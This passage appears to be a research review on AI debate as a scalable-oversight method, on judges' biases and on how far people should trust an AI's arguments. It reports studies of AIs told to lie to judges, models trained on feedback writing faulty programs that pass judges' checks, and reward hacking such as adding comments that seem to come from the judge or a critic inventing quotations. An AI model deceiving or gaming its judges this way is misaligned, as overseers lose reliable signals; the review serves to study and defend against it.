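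The COVID-19 study makes a rough comparison possible if the share of people who sided with an AI stands in for the judge's probability.

| Situation | Sided with the truth | Sided with the falsehood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing any AI | 62.3% | 37.7% | 0.50 |
| After a consultancy | 83.9% | 62.6% | 0.29 |
| After a debate | 70.1% | 29.9% | 0.85 |

Debate looks better by this measure than it did before. It rewards an AI more for telling the truth than consultancy does, and consultancy rewards truth less than asking people what they already think. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people sided with the falsehood more often than the truth before the debate, which gives a score of −0.35. An AI rewarded for agreeing with them would therefore have done better by lying. After the debate, the score was 0.31.

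The right measure depends on the purpose. A patient who wants a correct answer today should care about how accurate her judgments are, and she may do well with one good chatbot. A developer who trains a model on people's verdicts should care about the agent score difference, because the model will learn whatever those verdicts reward.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small test with 100 grade-school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate had the highest score. Consultancy did worse than giving the judge no argument at all, and worse than letting it read an AI's argument without asking questions. Questioning the AI seems to have given it more chances to mislead this judge. The AIs lied only because the researchers told them to, and a model that had learned to lie by itself might be better at it.

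### When debate helps AI judges

Developers can't ask people to judge every answer, so they want weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Neither had to defend a position it thought was false, which made the comparison with consultancy fairer.

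Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added almost nothing.

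Debate may also be the wrong format for some judges. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two AIs look for the exact point where they disagreed and let them change their minds. On expert-level questions, AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that both AIs are trying to find the truth, so the method doesn't protect against one that isn't.

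These results may not carry over to people. Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with AI judges, which mostly had the facts already. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could have been due to chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a mistaken general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, whereas the accuracy of people with mistaken beliefs rose from 20.0% to 44.4%.

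Whether a judge can check a critic's argument also depends on the question. An AI judge can work through a short program to see whether a critic's counterexample breaks it, but a patient can't check a claim about a medical trial that way. A current AI critic will often have information the patient lacks, but that helps her only if she checks what it says, and most people in the experiment with linked sources never clicked on one.

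## Errors that judges make, and remedies

A judge can weigh objections badly even when a debate has raised every important one. The harm depends partly on whether other judges make the same mistake. Random errors differ from one judge to the next, so a large panel cancels most of them out, but adding judges doesn't remove a systematic error, because it skews their judgments in the same direction.

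### Why more judges may not help

If many judges each have a 60% chance of being right on every question and make their mistakes independently, the majority will nearly always be right.

Suppose the judges share a bias, such as a liking for newer treatments. The bias has no effect on 70% of questions, and each judge is right 75% of the time on those. It misleads them on the other 30%, where each is right only 25% of the time. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right much less often than before.

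| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |

With a shared bias, no panel can exceed 70% accuracy, because a larger panel only makes the wrong verdict on the biased questions more certain. The vote split doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, since about three quarters of the panel agree on a typical question whether they are right or wrong.

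Systematic errors also do more damage in training, because a model can learn to exploit a consistent bias, such as a judge's preference for newer treatments. Researchers call this judge hacking. Random errors make the training signal noisier, but they follow no pattern for a model to exploit.

### Strong judges and weak judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge can follow arguments she couldn't have come up with, and she corrects a bias once somebody points it out, so debate improves her verdicts. A weak judge accepts misleading evidence that fits her bias and dismisses the reply. AIs trained to persuade her will then get better at exploiting that bias. If this is right, debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold, and backfires otherwise.

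Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition and mention two ways it could be wrong. There might be a wide middle range instead of a sharp boundary, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges often fall below it.

To test the idea, researchers would need judges of different abilities, questions with known answers and debaters who keep getting better at winning. If the idea is right, strong judges will become more accurate as the debaters improve, and weak judges will become less accurate. It would be wrong if better debaters made all judges more accurate, or all judges less accurate. The debaters have to be skilled. Otherwise, the honest side might win only because the liar lacks practice.

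The existing evidence covers parts of this, mostly with AI judges:

- In the preliminary experiments of *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), more capable judges gave debaters a stronger incentive to tell the truth. Consultancy showed no such pattern. This fits the idea of an amplifier but doesn't establish a threshold.
- *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* varied the size of the AI judge and its instructions. With debate, the judge's score stayed within about 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, while with consultancy it moved with the judge. In that range, at least, the judge's own ability made little difference to debate.
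- The people with mistaken beliefs in the study by Carro and colleagues became more accurate after a debate, although one might have expected debate to amplify their mistakes. But nobody had trained those debaters to win, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when an AI has learned a judge's weaknesses.

Developers can look for better judges or train the ones they have. Irving and Askell point to research on forecasting, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept their lead for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions for a year or more. Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges" in a similar way, and to stop AI systems from answering the kinds of questions that people judge badly. Their plan requires skill in judging arguments to carry over from one subject to another, and whether it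 does is still an open question.

### Detective cases

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether presentation can sway human judges when both sides have the same evidence. The study used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants read one debate but not the story behind it, and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

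Some participants read an ordinary debate. Others read one in which the researchers had changed how one side presented its case to appeal to one of four biases: giving too much weight to early information, preferring longer arguments, being impressed by jargon, or overlooking fallacies. The researchers altered the truthful side in half of these debates and the false side in the other half.

The alterations shifted verdicts toward the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half the time would therefore win about 59% of the time if altered. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The study gives good evidence that presentation affects verdicts, but very little evidence about which bias has the largest effect.

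The 8.6-point figure may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one AI judge in a pretest. It could also understate what an AI might achieve after practicing against human judges thousands of times. They told the debaters what to do and did not test whether training would lead them to do it unprompted.

Speaking order seemed to matter more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two. Some or all of the 22-point difference could therefore be because the two stories with the truthful side first were easier.

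If order does matter, an easy remedy is to have half the judges read the debate in one order and half in the other, much as Carro and colleagues did by preparing a swapped version of every debate. Each judge is still as biased as before, but the bias no longer favors the same side every time, so it can average out across a panel.

Only 30% of participants who read a debate with an altered presentation could say afterward which side it favored. Those who could had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who could not. Noticing the bias may have protected them, but people may also have been more likely to say the debate favored a side once they had decided against that side.

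Many participants also explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity.

### Looking things up and becoming more confident

People judging an AI's answer can often look for more evidence, unlike readers of a detective story. *Confirmation bias* examines whether this helps, starting with a well-known 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. In it, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, which seemed to show that people can get good answers from a model by questioning it critically.

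The reanalysis suggests a simpler explanation, that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On a test of factual knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who ended up with the wrong one (5.6), and those who sent none did best.

Suppose each question has two possible answers. A woman knows 30% of the answers and guesses the others, so she is right 65% of the time. An AI is right 70% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers what she knows and otherwise copies the AI, she will be right 79% of the time. The pair is more accurate than either of them alone, even though she hasn't evaluated any arguments. If the questions become so hard that she knows none of the answers, the pair will be exactly as accurate as the AI, and she will catch none of its mistakes.

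The evidence for this strategy is indirect, because harder questions could also have led to longer conversations and more wrong answers. The pattern did not appear on a second test, about long stories that people had no time to finish reading. The strategy wouldn't have worked there, since people would rarely have known the answer.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions over several weeks. The questions were about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half of them also got a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

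Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so even after doing research, people did no better than if they had copied its answers.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Many took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

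In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose when it should have fallen. Suppose a judge is 75% confident in an answer, and her search would find a contradiction 20% of the time if the answer were wrong, and never if it were right. Her confidence should rise only to 79% if she finds nothing, and drop to zero if she finds a contradiction. Over many wrong answers, it should therefore average about 63%.

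The lists may have failed because they weren't very good. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might write better lists. The experiment also didn't test debate. But it suggests a useful standard for any method of helping judges: they should do better with it than by copying the AI's answers. When the study came out, its researchers knew of no published test in which human judges had met this standard with a leading model that chose its own answers.

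### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Most of these experiments count a judge as successful if she reaches the right verdict, whatever her reason. Suppose a chatbot wrongly recommends knee surgery and a patient rejects the advice because it sounds too confident. She is right this time, but she would accept the same bad advice in a modest tone, and she might reject good advice that sounds confident.

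*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets for studying this problem, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. The datasets contain long solutions to difficult questions. Experts have confirmed the correct solutions and identified the errors in most of the flawed ones. Researchers can test whether a judge recognizes that a solution is flawed and, separately, whether the judge finds the same error as the experts.

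Recchia and colleagues tried this with AI models from 2024 and 2025. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at finding the errors. Verdicts alone would not have shown this difference.

In the hardest test, judges must explain what is wrong with arguments that reach the right verdict about whether a computer program works but give faulty reasons. The best model found the fault recorded by an expert in 40% of cases, and other human experts found it in 26%. On the main set of flawed arguments about programs, the figures were 77% and 60%. Both models and people seem to check the reasoning less carefully when they agree with the conclusion.

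The 26% figure may understate how well people find flaws. If an argument has several faults, a programmer could name a real one and still not match the expert's description. An AI model also decided whether two descriptions matched. Researchers can still use the datasets to check whether debaters win by pointing out real flaws or by inventing them, which they can't tell from a judge's verdict alone.

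### When judges' errors enter training

The best-known experiment on this subject is by Wen and colleagues (2024). In their three setups, training on feedback raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The programming part shows how a model can exploit a systematic error by judges. People usually tested a program with two or three simple examples, and the trained model wrote faulty programs that passed such tests.

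That experiment is weaker evidence than it first seemed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems in its code. In the reading task, the model had to answer questions about a story, but the software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed. The reward model scored the answers without access to the story. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and training could teach it little except how to sound correct.

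Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three setups with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was learning to fool the reward model. They didn't repeat the human judging or retrain a model on the programming task, where the software had also cut off about a third of the problems. They agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that the original experiment probably exaggerates how strongly models respond to it in ordinary training.

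In a more recent experiment at Google DeepMind, an AI judge was fooled during training, and a debate opponent made this less likely. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition mathematics and used a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They used the correct answers only for measurement.

When the model trained alone, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned tricks such as adding comments that seemed to come from the judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, arguing against each solution and receiving a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The judge's ability to recognize correct answers stayed about the same, and the model's accuracy remained near its peak.

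| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers, a gain of only 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse afterward. Developers without correct answers to compare with can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

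Just showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better didn't work. The model learned to fool the judge even faster than when it trained alone. The judge seems to have needed an opponent with an incentive to find flaws in the model's answer.

The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early trials with no limit on length, it wrote so much that it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 50 to 150 words, which may also have kept it from explaining subtle errors. Even then it sometimes used bold type and exaggerated accusations. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it made up quotations. Letting the first AI reply to the critic helped that judge considerably, which suggests that any threshold of ability depends on the debate's format as well as the judge.

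Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the ideal critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They are less worried about a dishonest critic because developers would discard it after training and keep only the model that answers questions. But they didn't find the critic's behavior reassuring.

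In a separate test, a critic that trained with the correct answers learned to recognize wrong solutions well but made only slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth. Persuading a judge is a different skill from knowing the right answer, and it may limit how much debate can achieve. It's unclear how far any of these results apply to human judges, or to questions less clear-cut than mathematics.

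### Checklists and checkable evidence

Liu and colleagues suggest that judges fill in a checklist before giving a verdict, for example by noting whether the evidence supports each claim and whether each side answered the other's objections. They point to work on courtroom judges, where checklists made different judges' decisions more alike. But if judges share a bias, a checklist could make them agree on the wrong verdict more often.

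Nobody seems to have tested checklists with human judges of AI debates. GPT-4's lists of things to look into, which were similar to checklists, didn't help. Some participants may have worked through them mechanically instead of thinking about the answer. A short list written by someone who knows where mistakes usually occur might work better.

Another remedy might be to direct judges to evidence that bears closely on the answer. In the detective study, people who focused on physical evidence were right far more often, but they had chosen to do so themselves. They may have been more careful readers, or the physical evidence in their story may have happened to point to the culprit. Researchers would have to tell randomly chosen judges to focus on such evidence to find out whether doing so helps.

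Even if it does, AI debaters could adapt to judges who look for physical evidence by emphasizing whatever physical evidence favors their side. The advice is harder to exploit if the judge can check how the evidence relates to the question.

### Varied panels

A panel can correct a systematic error if its members don't all share it. Suppose three judges each get a fifth of the questions wrong. If they all get the same fifth wrong, the majority will be right 80% of the time. If no two of them get the same question wrong, at least two will be right on every question, so the majority will always be right.

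Carro and colleagues found that voting improved people's accuracy after a debate, but no way of combining AI judges' verdicts significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. One possible reason is that AI models learn from similar text and so make similar mistakes.

Carro and colleagues also looked at judges who were in the minority on panels that discussed the debate. When the panel's members were similar, judges who were right gave in to the majority more often than judges who were wrong came around to the right answer, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

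Variety among judges can't help with a mistake that nearly everyone makes. It is also hard to know in advance which differences between people matter. A panel could include people of many ages and professions who all find long answers more convincing.

### Rules that allow for human error

The remedies so far are meant to improve the judge. Another approach is to change the rules of debate so that her mistakes matter less. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI should lose if its argument depends too heavily on any one piece of evidence.

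Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field support some conclusion, and lists two thirds of them as support. If fewer than half do, she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those on her list. An opponent, Bob, who checks a random paper from the list has at least a 25% chance of exposing an error. After ten independent picks, the chance is about 94%.

If Alice had claimed that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single mistake would change the result, so Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, she loses if he objects that her argument is too sensitive to a single mistake.

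An argument may also have several levels, because each paper's reliability may itself need defending. Bob's chances at each level then multiply. If he has a 25% chance at each of three levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching an error on each try, so he may need many tries. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it uses people's verdicts but no information about how people reach them.

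The proof assumes that people judge the small claims at the end correctly. If judges consistently approve a certain kind of bad paper, Bob can pick one of those papers and still lose.

A 2025 proposal for dealing with this problem assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, ε, without knowing which ones. In a debate, Bob may then overrule up to a share ε of the human judgments and substitute his own answers. If both AIs had unlimited computing power, Alice could win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors. For example, if ε were 5%, Bob could overrule four of the 99 judgments about papers. Alice would still have a majority if she started with 66 supporting papers, but not if she started with 50.

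Bob must not be free to choose which judgments to overrule as the debate goes on, so under the proposal, a copy of him saved before the debate makes that choice. The judge can test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many judgments. The drawback is that the copy has to anticipate a great deal before hearing any arguments.

The proposal itself raises a more basic difficulty, which is deciding which questions ε should refer to. If it means 5% of all the questions people ordinarily answer, the hundred or so judgments in one debate are such a tiny part of these that Bob could overrule them all, and Alice could never win. If it means 5% of the questions that come up in debates, Bob's power is limited, but the assumption about people becomes doubtful, because skilled debaters may steer toward strange questions that people get wrong much more often.

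One critic asked how anyone could measure ε when debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Researchers could give a sample of the questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and count how often the original judges disagree with them. This would miss mistakes that both groups make. Another suggestion is to raise ε until debate stops producing useful answers, then lower it slightly. This would show how much error the method can allow for, but not how much error judges make.

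AI debaters could also lead people into subjects where human judgment has no track record. In philosophy, for example, people can take generations to notice that an attractive argument is wrong. Judges might still recognize the limits of what they know without knowing what lies beyond them. Physicists saw signs that Newton's theory failed in some conditions well before they had anything to replace it. A debate could then end with the verdict that people can't reliably judge the question. A developer who respected that verdict would have to give up some answers that a less careful competitor might use.

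## How much to trust an AI's argument

Before acting on an AI's answer, a person needs a rough idea of how likely it is to be right, which depends on how often such arguments turn out to be right. They also need to know roughly how likely it must be to justify acting on it, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Measuring a judge

A judge is calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right, so that 70% of the answers she considers 70% likely to be right are right. She discriminates if she is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Appropriate reliance concerns what she does with an answer, and *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Nobody does that every time, and accepting an answer that has a 95% chance of being right is reasonable even if it turns out to be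 wrong, so the definition is only useful over many decisions.

Suppose a judge rates eight answers, four of them right, and accepts those she considers more than 50% likely.

| Her confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.83 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.52 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.04 |

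The Brier score averages the squared differences between her confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Hers is 1.91 ÷ 8, or about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every time. Her one confident mistake accounts for 0.81 of the 1.91.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so researchers also measure them separately. For calibration, they take the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers in each row, then average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. Her expected calibration error is about 16 percentage points. For discrimination, they compare every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right one had higher confidence, with ties counting as half. She scores 11 out of 16, or 0.69. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for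 perfect discrimination.

Signal detection theory needs only her decisions. She accepted three of the four right answers (H = 0.75) and two of the four wrong ones (F = 0.5). Sensitivity, d′, measures how well she tells them apart, and the criterion, c, measures how readily she accepts answers of any kind:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.75) = 0.67. Her sensitivity is therefore 0.67, where 0 would mean no discrimination. Her criterion is −0.34, and the minus sign means she leans toward accepting.

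Good calibration alone isn't very useful. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) describes a task on which an AI is right exactly half the time. Someone who gives every answer a 50% chance of being right has no calibration error, and neither does someone who knows exactly which answers are right.

A model's estimates of its own chances can be too high and still help rank problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. On the 87 conjectures that turned out to be suitable, its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. But its estimates ranked the conjectures better than chance,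 with an AUC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician shouldn't believe these percentages but could still use them to decide which conjecture to try first. With enough past results, she could also correct them. The model settled three of the eight conjectures it had rated in the 80s, so a similar rating next time might mean something like 40%.

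### How far a convincing argument should move belief

Suppose an argument has convinced her. How much that should change her belief depends on how often such arguments convince her when their conclusions are true and how often they do so when they are false. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

odds after being convinced = odds before × P(convinced | true) ÷ P(convinced | false)

If a reader starts at even odds on a claim, and AI arguments convince her 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, a convincing argument should move her odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If arguments for false claims convince her only 30% of the time, she should be 75% confident. If arguments for true and false claims convince her equally often, she should stay at 50%, however compelling she finds the argument.

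*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides real rates from four experiments. People answered science, logic and probability questions with two possible answers, then discussed some of them in writing with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. The table covers conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant's first answer. The last column shows what someone who starts from even odds and has these rates should believe after being convinced.

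| Adviser and question | Convinced people of truths | Convinced people of falsehoods | Belief from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, on answers people were confident of | 65% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5, first conversation, on answers people were confident of | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| GPT-5, on answers people were confident of | 78% | 63% | 55% |
| GPT-4.5, on the answers people were least sure of | 76% | 82% | 48% |

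The difference between the human advisers and GPT-5 could be due to chance, and so could the apparent advantage for falsehoods in the last row. But that row is probably the closest to the case of the woman with the painful knee, who has little knowledge to test an argument against. The fact that an argument convinces someone like her may be almost no evidence that it is true.

She might still have good reason to believe the chatbot, because her starting odds can include its record. Suppose it is right about 90% of the time on this kind of question. With GPT-5's rates, a convincing argument would raise her belief from 90% to only 92%, and one that failed to convince her would lower it to 84%. Nearly all of her confidence should therefore come from the record, and a failed argument should change her belief more than a convincing one.

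An organization could estimate these rates for its own reviewers by giving them true and false arguments on questions with known answers. Individuals can rarely do this, so they have to use rates from experiments on other people and other questions.

### What an independent check adds

The same rule applies to checks. Suppose a convincing argument has left her 60% confident in a claim, and she then looks something up to check it. If a true claim would pass this check 90% of the time and a false one 30%, a pass triples her odds and raises her confidence to 82%, while a failure lowers it to 18%.

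These rates have to hold for claims that have already convinced her, because her checks may miss the same falsehoods that fooled her. A check is most useful when it uses information from outside the AI's account, such as a trial's list of excluded patients.

Agreement between AI systems can serve as a check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from two quiz tournaments, in which 23 experienced players formed teams. Each team gave its own answer to a question, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then settled on a final answer. One of the researchers, who knew such tournaments well, watched recordings and noted why teams revised their answers. When teams revised an answer because the AIs agreed, the new answer was right every time.

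Agreement still misled teams sometimes. When one AI backed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct first answer more than 10% of the time. The perfect score covers only the revisions that the observer attributed to agreement, so it doesn't show that AIs are always right when they agree.

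### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, L the loss from accepting it if it is false, and G the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and rejecting has an expected loss of pG. Accepting is better when (1 − p)L < pG, which rearranges to

p > L ÷ (L + G).

Suppose the chatbot says that a $20 knee sleeve will ease the woman's pain. If she buys it and the claim is false, she loses $20. If she doesn't buy it and the claim is true, she misses relief that she values at $60 more than the price. The threshold is 20 ÷ (20 + 60), or 25%, so she should buy the sleeve if she thinks its chance of working is higher than that, even if she thinks it probably won't work.

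Now suppose a chatbot says that surgery will help her. If it is wrong and she agrees, she has an operation and recovery for nothing and may speed up her arthritis. If it is right and she says no, she loses some months, because she can usually have the operation later. If she considers the first loss nine times as bad as the second, her threshold for agreeing to surgery is 90%. The threshold is so high because she can change her mind later if she says no.

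She can also use the threshold to decide which checks are worth making. At 60%, she should decline the surgery. A pass on the check described above would raise her confidence to 82%, still short of 90%, so that check alone can't change her decision and isn't worth making. Passes on two independent checks of the same quality would raise it to 93%. If she has the operation only when both pass, her expected loss falls from 0.60 to 0.44, counting the loss of a few months as 1. The two checks are worth making if the the burden of making them is less than 0.16 on the same scale.

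If accepting a false conclusion and rejecting a true one both become ten times as harmful, the certainty needed to accept a conclusion stays the same, but every check becomes ten times as valuable. Higher stakes are therefore always a reason to check more, but they justify demanding more certainty only if accepting a false conclusion becomes worse relative to rejecting a true one.

### How calibrated people are

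All of this assumes that people can judge reasonably well how likely an AI's answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 people and three older models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Participants saw a model's answer and an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. As is normal for users, they didn't see the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer.

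The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates barely did, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. As a result, the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time, and someone used to easier questions would expect better.

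Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People also trusted an answer much less when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure." Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the judgments in which the two agreed. People's calibration and discrimination improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't. Knowing that a model is unsure helps people see when to look further, but not which answer is right.

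Current models can say how sure they are, but these estimates need correcting. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence, like people's, exceeds their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

AI advice can also make people worse at judging what they know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI that the researchers had chosen because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

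In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time with it. Another experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. People without the AI gave an average rating of 30 and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with the AI gave an average rating of 76 and were right 10% of the time.

Financial incentives helped only a little. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Because the gain and loss were equal, answering was worthwhile only for someone more than 50% confident. People who saw the AI's advice declined 7% of the questions and got 14% right, which works out to a loss of about 39 cents over six questions. Those without it declined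 39% and got 27% right, for a loss of about 4 cents.

In these experiments, people became more confident when an answer was available, whatever its quality. The results can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions the AI would get wrong. The experiments also didn't test whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right, which would often be sensible.

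Jones and colleagues looked at whether people learn from an AI's mistakes. In one experiment, the AI argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that participants had given with an average confidence of 95%.

| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% gave in | 21% gave in |
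| People did not learn the correct answers | 38% gave in | 48% gave in |

People who learned the correct answers adjusted their trust to the AI's record. Those who didn't trusted an AI that had always been wrong about as much as one that had always been right (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Most users are like the second group, since they seldom find out whether a chatbot's answer was right.

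### Displayed confidence and warnings

Showing people how confident the AI is might be the simplest way to help them. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or icons for sources. These indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people considered the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't show whether people would have made better decisions with the indicators.

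Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users and found that they interpreted confidence percentages differently, which is one reason the percentages may not help. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

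In the quiz tournaments, teams that followed the AIs' confidence scores when revising an answer were right only 52.3% of the time. The scores came from different systems and weren't comparable. When asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, which is correct, with 87%.

Earlier studies reviewed in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found that showing confidence scores made people accept high-confidence recommendations more often without improving their decisions, partly because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. They also found that hedged wording made people less likely to accept recommendations but didn't improve accuracy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining the AI's uncertainty didn't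 change how confident people were in their decisions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends against presenting a model's confident wording as a probability unless someone has validated it for that task.

General warnings seem to lower people's trust in AI without making them more selective about when to trust it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment with 500 people in which information about risks reduced trust in AI for health questions but did not make people more confident about when to rely on it.

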